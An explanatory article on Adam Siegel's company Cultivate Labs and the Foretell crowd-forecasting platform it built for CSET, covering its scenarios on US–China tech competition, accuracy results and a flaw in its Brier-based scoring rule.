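# Adam Siegel, Cultivate Labs and the Foretell forecasting platform

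## Who built Foretell and why

Foretell was a public website where people forecast events in artificial intelligence, semiconductors, US–China competition and technology policy. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, opened it in June 2020 as a pilot. Cultivate Labs, a Chicago company that Adam Siegel co-founded and runs as chief executive, built and maintained the site. The project later moved, under new names, to the University of Maryland and then to the research organisation RAND, which has since closed it.

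### How crowd forecasting works

A crowd forecast starts with a dated question whose answer anyone can check afterwards. ARLIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) about using crowdsourced forecasting to “augment collective intelligence”*, an explainer from the Maryland laboratory that later took over the project, gives the example of whether the 2022 Olympics would be cancelled. One person puts the chance at 80 percent, another at 65 and a third at 90. The crowd forecast is their average, a little over 78 percent. Participants can change their numbers whenever they learn something, and the site recalculates the average each time. They usually also write a short rationale, so readers can find out why the number moved.

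When the date comes, the organisers look up what happened and declare the answer. This step, called resolution, is the main difference between this kind of forecasting and punditry. A commentator who predicts a cold war between the United States and China can argue for years about whether one arrived. Someone who gave a 30 percent chance to a specific event by a specific date gets a score, and over many questions the scores add up to a track record. Crowd forecasting also differs from opinion polling, which usually records what people like or want at one moment and needs a representative sample to be useful. A forecasting site asks people what they expect to happen, so it needs an informed crowd more than a representative one.

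Jason Matheny, who directed the US intelligence community's research agency from 2015 to 2018, explained why averaging helps in an interview for Statecraft's *How to Predict the Future*. Treat each person's estimate as a sum:

estimate = truth + random error + systematic bias

Averaging many estimates tends to cancel their random errors, because some are too high and others too low. Biases cancel only if they differ, which requires forecasters who use different sources and think in different ways. If a thousand forecasters all read the same newspaper, their average will reflect whatever it overlooks.

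Forecasting platforms commonly collect estimates through either a prediction market or a prediction poll. In a prediction market, participants trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) explain in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* that if a contract worth $1 on a North Korean nuclear test trades at $0.60, the price implies a roughly 60 percent chance of a test. In a prediction poll, participants type in a probability. Siegel's first company sold prediction markets, while Foretell was a prediction poll.

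### The tournament behind the idea

The method owes much of its standing in Washington to a competition. In 2005 the psychologist Philip Tetlock published a book on a long study in which 284 experts made about 29,000 predictions about world politics and had trouble beating even simple statistical models. Matheny read it and took up the problem at the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US intelligence agencies. He argued that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan were multi-trillion-dollar decisions, so even a one-point gain in the accuracy of such judgments would be worth tens of billions of dollars, and that almost nobody was funding research into how to achieve it.

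IARPA responded with the Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) programme, which ran from 2010 to 2015. According to the US government's case study, *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, five research teams recruited thousands of participants, who answered about 100 questions a year. Every day the teams sent their forecasts to an independent evaluator, who scored them against what happened and against a benchmark, the unweighted average of a separate group's forecasts. The questions ranged from the price of Brent crude oil to clashes between China and Japan in the East China Sea.

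The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won clearly. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the project's best methods were on the right side of 50/50 for 86.2 percent of all daily forecasts. It puts the project 60 percent ahead of the plain average of untrained people working alone and 40 percent ahead of the other teams. The government case study gives a margin of about 70 percent over the benchmark. Both accounts come from interested parties, the winners and the sponsor, but neither party did the daily scoring.

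Recruiting and keeping better forecasters, training them to avoid common biases, and having them work in teams or markets each gave the Good Judgment Project an advantage of roughly 10 percent. Its statistical methods added a further 35 percent. The winning algorithms gave more weight to people with good records and then moved the combined forecast closer to 0 or 100 percent, so that an average of 70 percent might become 90. Each year the project also put the top 2 percent of its forecasters in elite teams. These "superforecasters" kept their edge from one year to the next, although some experts had predicted they would not. Foretell usually took a plain average of its crowd's forecasts, which is close to the baseline the Good Judgment Project beat, so the project's winning margin does not automatically carry over to Foretell.

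Policy institutions still had good reasons to be interested. An analyst who writes that something "might happen" may mean a 10 percent chance or a 90 percent chance, and no one can hold the analyst to either. Numerical forecasts remove that ambiguity, and a crowd can produce them in hours, while conventional analysis may take days or weeks.

American intelligence agencies nevertheless made little use of what they had paid for. Alongside ACE, they ran a prediction market on their classified network. It drew an estimated 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people and was more accurate than traditional intelligence reports. One official whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports cited the market. No agency would take it over permanently, and its funding expired in 2020. Part of the trouble was the kind of question policymakers ask. The Economist's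 *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) observed that they want to know things like what Russia wants, and no one can score an answer to that. Tetlock calls this the trade-off between rigour and relevance.

CSET was a natural place to try again because Matheny had founded it after leaving IARPA. Robert Cardillo later advised on Foretell's first report. Matheny credits him and two other intelligence officials with protecting the forecasting research inside government.

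### Siegel, Inkling and Cultivate Labs

Before working on forecasting, Siegel spent a decade as a technology consultant at Accenture, according to the Belfer Center's short biography, *Adam Siegel*. In 2005 the programmer Nathan Kontny approached him about starting a company, and the two applied to Y Combinator, a start-up investor that had then funded only one group of companies. Siegel wrote in a farewell post for Inkling (2015) that the interview seemed to him to depend on Kontny's skill as a developer and the logo of a political blog Siegel had been writing, and hardly at all on their idea. They accepted $18,000 from Y Combinator, quit their jobs and built Inkling Markets, which sold companies prediction markets to run among their own staff.

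Siegel's fullest account of what he thought such markets were for is *Inkling* (Siegel 2009), an article in an academic journal on prediction markets. It opens with a project manager at an energy company who is rolling out Windows Vista to 10,000 people. The project is late and over budget. Three vice-presidents are responsible for it, and their deputies are hiding the extent of the problem. Going over the deputies' heads would end the manager's career. An anonymous market on the finishing date would let everyone who knows the truth reveal it at once, without anyone taking the blame.

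Siegel put less weight on accuracy than most advocates of forecasting. He wrote that more accurate forecasts were a benefit, but that it might matter just as much for managers to learn what their employees believed, even when the employees were wrong. He called the markets an "early warning system" and urged clients to let any employee post a question. He also expected resistance from people who had risen by controlling information.

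Inkling grew quickly for a company that began with two people. Its software used an automated market maker, a program based on the economist Robin Hanson's work that is always ready to buy or sell, so newcomers never have to wait for another trader. CNN used the software for its market on the 2008 US elections, which saw close to 3 million trades by more than 55,000 people in nine months. Other clients included Cisco, Chevron and Johnson & Johnson. Inkling was an early vendor that made corporate prediction markets easier to run. Koleman Strumpf, the economist who edited the journal issue in which Siegel's article appeared, dated the first known corporate markets to about a decade before 2009, well before Inkling existed. The Belfer Center's biography is therefore too generous in crediting Inkling with introducing companies to the internal use of prediction markets.

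Kontny left in 2011. Siegel then formed Cultivate Labs with a new partner, Ben Roesch, and the company bought Inkling. The Belfer Center gives 2014 as the founding year. Siegel announced the change to Inkling's customers in September 2015, along with plans for an entirely rebuilt forecasting platform.

By 2020 Cultivate was supplying several of the best-known forecasting sites. It built the platform for Good Judgment Open, the public site of the company that grew out of Tetlock's project. It also wrote the software for Cosmic Bazaar, a forecasting tournament for British officials. Cosmic Bazaar opened in April 2020, two months before Foretell, and drew 1,300 forecasters from 41 government departments and several allied countries in its first year. Ingber reports in *Foreign powers are using prediction markets to support their spies* that the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence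 used Cultivate's software when it tried out a prediction market. CSET did not need to commission a new forecasting system, because Cultivate already had one and had years of experience with similar customers.

### The launch and the division of labour

CSET's *Introducing Foretell*, published on 8 June 2020, a few months into the Covid-19 pandemic, posed the question of what the technology-security landscape would look like in 2025. Experts were offering striking and sometimes conflicting answers. Orville Schell saw the beginnings of a cold war with China. Minxin Pei expected the pandemic to expose the weakness of Xi Jinping's rule. Naomi Klein described a future in which high-speed digital connections turn homes into schools, doctor's offices, gyms and, if the state decides, jails.

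CSET thought predictions like these mattered to policy but were of limited use on their own. It proposed to link each one to nearer-term trends, and each trend to something measurable within three to 18 months, such as the volume of US–China trade by the end of 2020 or the likelihood of military conflict in the South China Sea by September 2020. Visitors could forecast those measures, suggest new ones, email their own scenarios, or just read the results.

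The idea of tying small questions to large ones came from Tetlock. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020), the project's first report, describes Foretell's approach as a variation on his proposal. In effect, CSET was trying to fix the weakness that made ACE's forecasts hard to use. This diagnosis was reasonable but incomplete. The officials Samotin and colleagues interviewed blamed bureaucratic politics even more often than a lack of interest in probabilities, and better questions do little about bureaucratic politics.

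Michael Page, a research fellow at CSET, led the project. He wrote the first report with two CSET colleagues, Catherine Aiken and Dewey Murdick. His name is on nine of the 18 project blog posts in CSET's index, more than anyone else's. Outside contributors wrote some of the scenarios.

Cultivate did more than supply the software. Page and colleagues thank the company for creating and maintaining the platform, especially staff members Vanessa Pineda and Carolyn Mehta. Pineda also wrote blog posts on how to forecast more accurately and on the site's group of selected "pro" forecasters, and the company announced new features on the blog under its own name. Most likely, CSET decided what to ask and how to interpret the answers, while Cultivate ran the site and did much of the work of supporting its users.

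Siegel's own role is much harder to establish. Page and colleagues thank him and 13 others for their input, including Roesch, Pineda, Mehta and Tetlock. His name does not appear on any of the posts in the blog index. The Economist quoted him in an article that also covered Foretell, but the quotes were about Cultivate's European clients and how to win the trust of decision-makers in general. No public account has turned up in which Siegel describes how Foretell came about or what he contributed to its design.

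Foretell resembles some of Siegel's earlier ideas. In 2009 he had recommended a "web" of questions about possible risks, open to suggestions from anyone, to provide early warning. Foretell also took suggestions from the public, and Page and colleagues hoped it would serve as a warning system. But they credit the central idea to Tetlock, and Siegel may have contributed only the kind of advice a client would ask of any experienced supplier. The evidence indicates that he founded and ran the company that made Foretell possible, and that the company stayed with the project through every change of owner.

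### Timeline

- **8 June 2020:** CSET launches Foretell.
- **31 January 2022:** Foretell becomes part of INFER (Integrated Forecasting and Estimates of Risk) at the University of Maryland, as announced by Russell (2022), in *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking*.
- **February 2024:** RAND and Cultivate Labs form a partnership to rebrand INFER, according to RAND (2024).
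- **September 2024:** INFER becomes the RAND Forecasting Initiative (RFI).
- **By December 2026:** RFI has closed, and RAND describes the site as a permanent read-only archive.

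## Turning questions about AI and China into forecasts

Page and colleagues set out five steps for linking Foretell's big question, what technology and security would look like in 2025, to trends that a crowd could forecast:

1. Start with a scenario, meaning a description of the policy world three to seven years ahead, and list its predictors, the nearer-term trends that would make it more or less likely.
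2. Find one or more metrics, such as a trade total, that can stand in for each predictor.
3. Collect each metric's past values, show them to the crowd and ask for a forecast of the next one.
4. Compare the crowd's forecast with a projection of the past trend.
5. Average the differences to see which way each predictor is moving.

### Three worlds for 2025

The first step was a set of scenarios in *Three Possible 2025 Worlds that Should Inform Policy Today* (Aiken and Page, 2020), based on whether US–China tensions would rise or fall and whether the AI industry would prosper or decline.

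In the "Domestic & Securitized" world, tensions rise and the industry declines. The economy deteriorates through 2021 and does not recover, and the United States and China cut almost all their economic ties. Private investors stop funding speculative AI projects while defence funding grows, and researchers publish less, partly because defence grants restrict publication.

"Virtually Integrated" is the optimistic scenario, with lower tensions and a booming industry. Technology companies that began hiring remote staff during the pandemic keep doing so and end up with global workforces. The public has become used to automation and wants more of it.

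In "Tense Economic-Security Balance", tensions rise but the industry still booms. Balancing economic interests against security becomes the defining issue in American politics, and technology companies resist restrictions on whom they hire and where they sell.

Aiken and Page left out a fourth combination, in which tensions ease and the industry declines. They thought its most likely cause would be an "AI winter", a slump in the field itself, which would make AI less central to security policy. Four months later, Page and colleagues gave a different reason for leaving it out, which was that they considered this world unlikely after consulting experts. Either reason is good enough for a planning exercise, but the three remaining scenarios do not cover every possible future, which is a problem for anyone who wants to assign them probabilities.

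The scenarios mattered because they call for different policies. Export controls, for example, play a different role when the AI industry spans both countries. A government can prepare for all three scenarios at once, but doing so has drawbacks, so it would help to know which one is becoming more likely.

### Choosing what to measure

Page and colleagues used four metrics for rising US–China tensions: trade between the two countries, the share of US "O" visas going to Chinese nationals, unfavourable American opinion of China, and Chinese military incursions into Japanese airspace. What Foretell tracked depended partly on what data were already being collected. Aiken and Page listed eight predictors for the Tense scenario but had no metric for three of them, including growing disputes over the openness of research, and asked readers for suggestions. By October 2020 the published analysis of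 that scenario used only three predictors.

Forecasters on these questions usually divided 100 percent probability among five ranges. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How many postings for U.S. jobs requiring machine learning skills* (2020) covered January to March 2021. The crowd thought 38,000 to 46,000 postings most likely, but the actual number was above 54,000, an outcome the crowd had given an 11 percent chance.

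The crowd did better on Pentagon spending. In the initiative's *How much will the U.S. Department of Defense spend on AI research* (2020), 83 people forecast the value of AI research contracts for the second half of 2020. The data service Bloomberg Government determined which contracts counted as AI. The crowd correctly considered $400 million to $500 million the most likely range, but gave nearly as much weight to a higher figure.

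As a proxy for the movement of talent, CSET asked about O-1 visas, which go to people with extraordinary ability in fields such as science and business. For *What percentage of O-1 visas will go to Chinese nationals* (2020), which covered July to September 2020, the crowd favoured 2 to 4 percent. The answer was under 2 percent, an outcome the crowd had given a 12 percent chance. CSET also asked about visas under each possible winner of the 2020 presidential election. Page (2020) reported in *Forecasting the Election’s Effect on “Extraordinary” Chinese Talent in the United States* that the crowd expected a lower Chinese share if Donald Trump won. At 2019 levels, the difference came to more than 300 people.

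The metric for openness in AI research was less direct. Page and Heston (2020), in *The U.S. AI Industry's Demand for AI-Skilled Researchers Is Increasing*, divided the number of AI publications from Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft by the number of those companies' job postings for researchers with machine-learning skills. Publications held roughly steady from 2013 to 2019 while the job postings increased more than sevenfold, so the ratio fell. It may have fallen because the companies were keeping more of their work secret, because each paper took more effort, or because less of the work was suitable for publication. Page and Heston left the cause open. Even with a perfect forecast of the ratio, a policymaker would not know whether research was becoming less open.

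### Measuring surprise

Once the forecasts were in, CSET needed a common scale for dollars, visas and job advertisements. Its answer was trend departure. The starting point is the historical projection, the value a metric would take if its past trend continued. CSET calculated it by exponential smoothing, a standard technique that extends a series into the future and gives recent data more weight. The formula is:

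trend departure = (value − historical projection) ÷ width of the projection's 95 percent confidence interval

The interval should contain the true value 95 percent of the time if the past is a good guide. It is narrower when the metric has been steady, so dividing by it makes a given change count for more.

CSET used US–China goods trade in 2020 to illustrate the calculation. The projection was $635 billion and the interval was $151 billion wide. The crowd's average forecast was $510 billion, and actual trade was $560 billion.

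- Forecast departure: (510 − 635) ÷ 151 = −0.8
- Actual departure: (560 − 635) ÷ 151 = −0.5
- Crowd's error: the gap between −0.8 and −0.5, or 0.3
- Projection's error: 0.5, because the projection amounts to a forecast of zero departure

The crowd correctly predicted that trade would fall short of its trend, and its forecast was closer than the projection. That was a modest achievement in a year when trade broke from its trend. Predicting no change from 2019, when trade was also about $560 billion, would have been almost exactly right and more accurate than either.

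### From metrics to scenarios

In October 2020 the crowd's forecasts implied a departure of 0.9 for falling trade, 1.1 for falling Chinese visas, 0.5 for unfavourable opinion and 0 for airspace incursions. Page and colleagues reversed the sign for trade and visas, since a fall in either suggests more tension. The average is:

(0.9 + 1.1 + 0.5 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.625, or about 0.6

The weights are a matter of judgment. If trade counts for half the total, airspace for a tenth and the other two metrics for a fifth each, the result rises to 0.8.

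The same procedure gave 0.2 for both Pentagon investment in AI research and commercial investment. Page and colleagues concluded that the future was moving away from Virtually Integrated and towards one of the two high-tension worlds. They thought Tense Economic-Security Balance was the slightly more likely of the two because commercial investment was holding up.

They did not go on to calculate a score for each scenario. With so few metrics, they wrote, a second round of averaging would magnify errors in the choice and weighting of predictors without adding insight. With equal weights, one pandemic-driven metric would have put Virtually Integrated, the scenario they considered least likely, in first place. That metric was hiring of remote software engineers, which had a departure of 5.2, far larger than anything else in the analysis, and a remote economy is a sign of Virtually Integrated.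 If the sign is reversed wherever a scenario calls for the opposite trend, Virtually Integrated scores about 0.9, Tense Economic-Security Balance 0.3 and Domestic & Securitized −0.9.

More metrics would make such an average steadier, but it still would not be a probability. A departure of 0.6 means that forecasters expect a value some distance from the trend. It does not mean a 60 percent chance of anything, and a departure can be negative or greater than 1. To get a probability, an analyst would need Bayes' rule:

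P(scenario | evidence) = P(evidence | scenario) × P(scenario) ÷ P(evidence)

The analyst must know how likely the scenario was to begin with, and how much more often the observed changes precede that scenario than they precede others. Foretell's metric questions supplied neither. The analyst must also avoid counting the same cause twice. For example, closed borders during a pandemic can reduce both trade and visas, even if relations between the two governments stay the same.

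Trend departure is useful for noticing surprises, but another drawback is that it can miss scenarios that come about because existing trends continue. If AI investment has been growing quickly and keeps growing at the same rate, its departure is zero, even though the industry is booming.

### The semiconductor scenarios

In a December 2020 post for CSET, Page and Saif Khan, a CSET specialist in semiconductor supply chains, applied the method to the narrower question of whether China will keep its access to foreign chips and to the foreign equipment it needs to make its own. They combined the possible answers for chips and for equipment into four scenarios.

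| | Access to foreign chips continues | Access to foreign chips shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| **Access to equipment continues** | I. China imports chips while building its own industry | III. China makes more of its own chips, many of them older types |
| **Access to equipment shrinks** | II. China stays dependent on imported chips | IV. China loses access to advanced chips |

Each scenario affects American leverage differently. In II, China keeps buying foreign chips because it cannot equip advanced factories, so Washington can still threaten to cut off the supply. In III, American chip companies lose Chinese customers and the research money they provided, while equipment makers prosper. In IV, both groups suffer lasting harm and the world's chip supply chain splits in two.

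Khan and Page chose seven metrics. Three track total Chinese chip imports, US chip exports to China and changes in chip export policy. Three more track the same things for equipment, and the seventh is the share of the top five equipment makers' revenue that comes from China. This design was better than the 2025 exercise in one important respect, because the two predictors define the scenarios, so what forecasters estimate is much closer to what policymakers want to know.

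The metrics could still mislead. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will be the value, in dollars, of all Chinese imports* (2020), the crowd expected lower equipment imports in 2021 than China recorded, and gave the correct range, $40 billion to $50 billion, a 13 percent chance. David and Stewart's *China Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Import Analysis* (2024) reports that imports grew again in 2023 as China built factories for less advanced, "foundational" chips. By then the United States had restricted sales of advanced equipment. CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* that these controls sped up Chinese efforts to replace American suppliers. A rising import total suggests scenario I or III even if China is losing access to the most advanced tools. Separate questions for advanced and older equipment would have been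 more informative.

### The first test

By March 2021, 16 of Foretell's metric questions had resolved, and Page compared the crowd's forecasts with the projections. The crowd's average error was 0.28, compared with 0.54 for the projections. CSET counted nine wins for the crowd, two losses and five ties, treating any difference below 0.1 as a tie. The figures below are rounded, so some errors differ slightly from the difference between the first two columns.

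| Metric | Crowd's forecast | Actual departure | Crowd error | Projection error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote software engineering jobs | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| O-1 visas to Chinese nationals | −0.7 | −1.5 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Privacy and security news | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| AI publications per job posting | −0.5 | −0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9* |
| Unfavourable US views of China | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
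| US–China trade | −0.8 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Negative coverage of facial recognition | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Pentagon AI grants | 0.0 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Funding for facial recognition companies | 0.0 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| AI publications | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Funding for private tech companies | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Pentagon AI contracts | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Machine-learning jobs | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
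| Big tech revenue | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Funding for start-ups | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Share of computer vision papers | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

*CSET's table lists 0.5 here, but CSET's formula gives an error of 0.9. The published average of 0.54 also requires 0.9, so this looks like a misprint that did not affect the result.

Two of the crowd's misses concerned facial recognition. Forecasters expected funding for the technology and controversy about it to stay on trend, but both fell. Page found such errors informative because they reveal where conventional wisdom is wrong. Under the scoring rules, both forecasts count as ties because the crowd had more or less repeated the trend projection.

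Page cautioned that the sample was small, that the forecasts covered periods of different lengths, and that some questions stayed open during the period being forecast, so forecasters may have seen part of the answer.

The last of these applies to the crowd's most impressive result. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What percentage of software engineer job postings* (2020) covered July to September 2020, but it opened on 17 August and closed on 23 September. The visa question also stayed open until two days before its period ended, while the State Department was publishing monthly figures. CSET recalculated the riskiest cases using earlier forecasts and found no material difference, but it did not list the questions it checked.

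The questions on remote jobs, Chinese visas and privacy news also account for about two thirds of the crowd's advantage. Without them, the average errors are roughly 0.25 for the crowd and 0.35 for the projections, a much smaller gap. The crowd's nine-to-two record is suggestive, but if the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time. Even that figure assumes the questions were independent, when the pandemic affected many of them at once.

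Another copy of the post, CSET's *Crowd Outperforms Projections from Historical Data in Early Results*, has figures less favourable to the crowd, with an error of 0.34 against 0.56 for the historical projections and the crowd ahead on half the metrics. This copy is probably the earlier version. The Pentagon contracts question officially resolved on 26 April 2021, a month after the post appeared, and a correction to that metric could explain the difference.

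The test is decent evidence that people reading the news in 2020 could improve on a formula that used only past data. It is weaker evidence about the quality of their probabilities. On remote jobs, the crowd's average was almost perfect, but the crowd had assigned a 57 percent probability to a range that turned out to be too high.

### What happened next

For trade in 2021, by contrast, the projection was more accurate than the crowd. Page and colleagues had reported a crowd forecast of $505 billion and a projection of $647 billion. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Top Trading Partners*, the total was $657.4 billion, so the projection missed by about $10 billion and the crowd by about $152 billion. Divided by the interval's width of $156 billion, the crowd's error was about 1.0, larger than any of its errors in the 16-metric test.

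Forecasters could update their forecasts until 1 March 2021, but the final crowd forecast in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will total U.S. trade volume with China* (2020) still gave only a 9 percent chance to a total above $640 billion. According to the question's background text, trade in the first eight months of 2020 was on pace for $498 billion a year, and forecasters probably relied too heavily on that figure. The miss shows the danger of treating a temporary shock as a new trend, but adding it to the other 16 would still leave the crowd ahead, at about 0.3 against 0.5.

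Tense Economic-Security Balance was the closest of the three scenarios to what happened in 2025. US goods trade with China fell to about $415 billion that year, based on the exports and imports in *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services* (2026), from the U.S. Census Bureau and U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis. That was 29 percent below the $582.5 billion in the Census Bureau's *Top Trading Partners* for 2024. Bloomberg's *Trump’s Tariffs Send US Trade Deficit With China to 21-Year Low* (2026) attributes the upheaval in trade to President Trump's tariffs.

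Meanwhile the AI industry boomed. American imports of computers rose by $101.4 billion in one year, and imports from Taiwan, the main source of advanced chips, rose by $85.2 billion. Commerce and security also conflicted. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from ITIF, another Washington think tank, modelled how much revenue, research spending and employment American chip companies could lose through export controls on China.

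Domestic & Securitized was right about the direction of US–China trade, but trade of $415 billion is far from the nearly complete break it described, and total US imports grew in 2025. The shrinking, defence-dependent AI industry it predicted never appeared. Virtually Integrated was wrong about tensions.

Page and colleagues' cautious reading from October 2020 therefore holds up well, though it is harder to credit the metrics for that. Relations with China were already deteriorating in 2020, and an expert could have reached the same conclusion without a crowd. Trade, one of the main measures of tension, was almost exactly on trend in 2021. Under Foretell's method, this would not have indicated rising tensions. Four years later, trade fell to well below its 2020 level.

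## Who forecast and how they were scored

The crowd behind these early results was small. Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020) put Foretell's membership at 1,000 in October 2020, four months after the launch. A month later, just over 500 people had accuracy scores, based on 20 resolved questions, according to Pineda's *The Making of a Top Forecaster* (2020). So about half the members had made a forecast that the site could score.

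Volunteer "ambassadors" supported the project, including Molly Hickman, a master's student in computer science, and Lennart Heim, who later worked on AI policy. In RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro*, Heim describes preparing at a workshop where people practised on questions such as how many cows there are on the planet.

In 2021 the project added a group of 50 "pro" forecasters. According to INFER's *Pro Forecasters* (2022), they made 45 percent of that year's forecasts and wrote more than 10,000 rationales. They were more accurate than the wider crowd, and some of their largest leads were on questions about China and technology. INFER then doubled the group to 100 and paid each member $200 a month for eight to ten hours' work.

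### What the best forecasters did

Pineda asked some of the top 1 to 2 percent how they worked. They began with a base rate, meaning how often similar things had happened before, and then adjusted it for the details of the case. When Nuño Sempere, a programmer in Austria who was leading the table at the time, could not find enough history, he liked to use a rule named after the mathematician Laplace. In Pineda's version, if something has not happened in the last four weeks, the chance that it happens in the fifth is one in five. (The textbook version gives one in six.)

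They also revised their forecasts often, usually by small amounts. Sempere updated about once a week, and many of his changes were smaller than five percentage points. He was on a team with Misha Yagudin and Eli Lifland. Each week they picked two questions, researched them separately and spent about an hour on Sunday debating where their answers differed.

None of the people Pineda interviewed was an expert in the subjects of the questions, and two had never actively made probability forecasts before. Their habits match what earlier research recommends. But Pineda interviewed only top-ranked forecasters, so we can't tell from the interviews whether less successful ones worked differently. Twenty questions is also a short record, and Sempere fell from first in November to fifth by the end of the season.

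### Scoring one forecast

Foretell scored forecasts with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors across all the possible answers:

Brier score = sum of (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for the answer that came true and 0 for the others. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 2, and a 50/50 guess on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

The leaderboards used the relative Brier score, which subtracts the crowd's score from the forecaster's. If a forecaster gives an event an 80 percent chance, the crowd gives it 60 percent and the event happens, the forecaster's relative score is negative, which means the forecaster was more accurate than the crowd.

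| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster's Brier score (80%) | 0.08 | 1.28 |
| Crowd's Brier score (60%) | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Relative Brier score | −0.24 | +0.56 |

The forecaster gains 0.24 by being right and loses 0.56 by being wrong. Ben Roesch, Siegel's partner at Cultivate, wrote that this imbalance was one of the most common complaints the company received, but it discourages exaggeration. If the true chance is 80 percent, the forecaster can expect a relative score of −0.08, which is better than the crowd. If the true chance is 60 percent, the same forecast has an expected score of +0.08, while an honest forecast of 60 percent would have scored zero. The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

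### Adding up days and questions

A forecast stayed active until its author changed it. The site scored it for every day it was active, and if someone forecast several times in one day, only the last number counted. Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann (2020), in *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts*, give the formula that Cultivate's platforms used:

question score = sum of (own Brier score − median Brier score that day) ÷ days the question was open

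The median is the middle score among everyone with an active forecast. Days before a person's first forecast add nothing to their score. In the example above, if the event happened at the end of a 100-day question, a forecaster who held 80 percent throughout would score −0.24, and one who joined halfway through with the same forecast would score −0.12.

Early forecasts therefore affect a forecaster's score more than late ones, whether they are right or wrong. Schuler and colleagues objected to penalizing early errors more heavily, because an error made a year in advance is easier to excuse than one made the day before. They proposed giving later errors more weight and applying the maximum penalty for every day without a forecast.

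Leaderboards then added up the scores from all resolved questions. Cultivate started a new leaderboard for the second season, which ran from April to December 2021, and kept an all-time leaderboard. Cultivate Labs' *Introducing Foretell Season 02* (2021) also announced reminders for anyone whose forecast was more than 30 days old.

Those reminders mattered because the crowd forecast was a plain average. INFER said in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) that it would later move to "more sophisticated aggregation methods", such as giving more weight to people with good records. The RAND Forecasting Initiative still described this as a future change in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024). Roesch had written that pushing the average towards 0 or 100 percent improved its Brier score, even when forecasters could see the crowd's number, so Cultivate knew of a simple adjustment that might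 have made the published forecasts more accurate.

### When honesty did not pay

Sempere began criticising forecasting tournaments while he was competing in them. *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions* (Sempere, 2020), a post he wrote with a collaborator, covered prizes, secrecy and the choice of questions. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) reported a more serious problem in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*. They proved that the scoring rule used by Foretell, Good Judgment Open and other Cultivate platforms was not proper, although it was based on the Brier score, which is proper.

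The problem comes from averaging the score over the number of days the question was open. If an event happens early, the question closes early, and the first few forecasts make up the whole score. If it never happens, the question stays open longer, and those same forecasts make up only a small part of the average.

Sempere and Lawsen imagine an event with a 10 percent chance of happening in two weeks. If it does not happen then, it never will, but the question stays open for a year. A forecaster enters a probability *p* for the first two weeks and zero after that.

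- **The event happens (10 percent):** the question closes, and the first forecast counts in full. The error is (1 − *p*)².
- **The event does not happen (90 percent):** the first forecast counts for two weeks out of 52. The error is (2/52) × *p*².

This uses only the error on "yes". Including "no" would double both figures without changing the best answer. The expected score is:

0.1 × (1 − *p*)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × *p*²

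It is lowest when:

*p* = 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52) ≈ 0.74

A forecaster who believes the chance is 10 percent should therefore enter 74 percent. The honest forecast of 10 percent has an expected penalty of 0.081, compared with 0.026 for 74 percent. Subtracting the crowd's score does not change which forecast is better, because the forecaster does not control that score.

The paper's more extreme example contains an arithmetic mistake. It concerns an event with a 1 percent chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question, and the paper prints a best answer of 99.86 percent, which the site would round to 100. That calculation has a 1 where 0.01 belongs. The correct figure is:

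0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 1/730) ≈ 0.88

An incentive to report 88 percent instead of 1 percent is still terrible, but the question would have to run for about 54 years to make 100 percent the best whole-number answer.

The flaw should not have affected questions about metrics such as a year's trade total, which nobody can know before the year ends. It did apply to questions about whether something would happen by a certain date. One Foretell question asked whether the US government would file an antitrust suit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook between January 2021 and January 2025. Yagudin commented that he would get a lot of points if the answer was yes, and that by the time the question could resolve as no, he would probably have stopped caring about his score. Sempere and Lawsen quote the comment and disclose that one of them was Yagudin's teammate.

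Few forecasters are likely to have worked out the algebra. Sempere and Lawsen suggest that people could learn the habit from their scores without noticing, or that those who already had it would rise up the rankings. As an example, they cite a Good Judgment Open question on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021, where they judged the early probabilities much too high. That fits their theory, but ordinary overreaction to the news could also explain it.

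### Replies and repairs

The company behind Good Judgment Open told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the problem and had raised it with IARPA during the ACE tournament, but that other participants had voted against fixing it. The private platform used by its professional superforecasters has a proper scoring rule.

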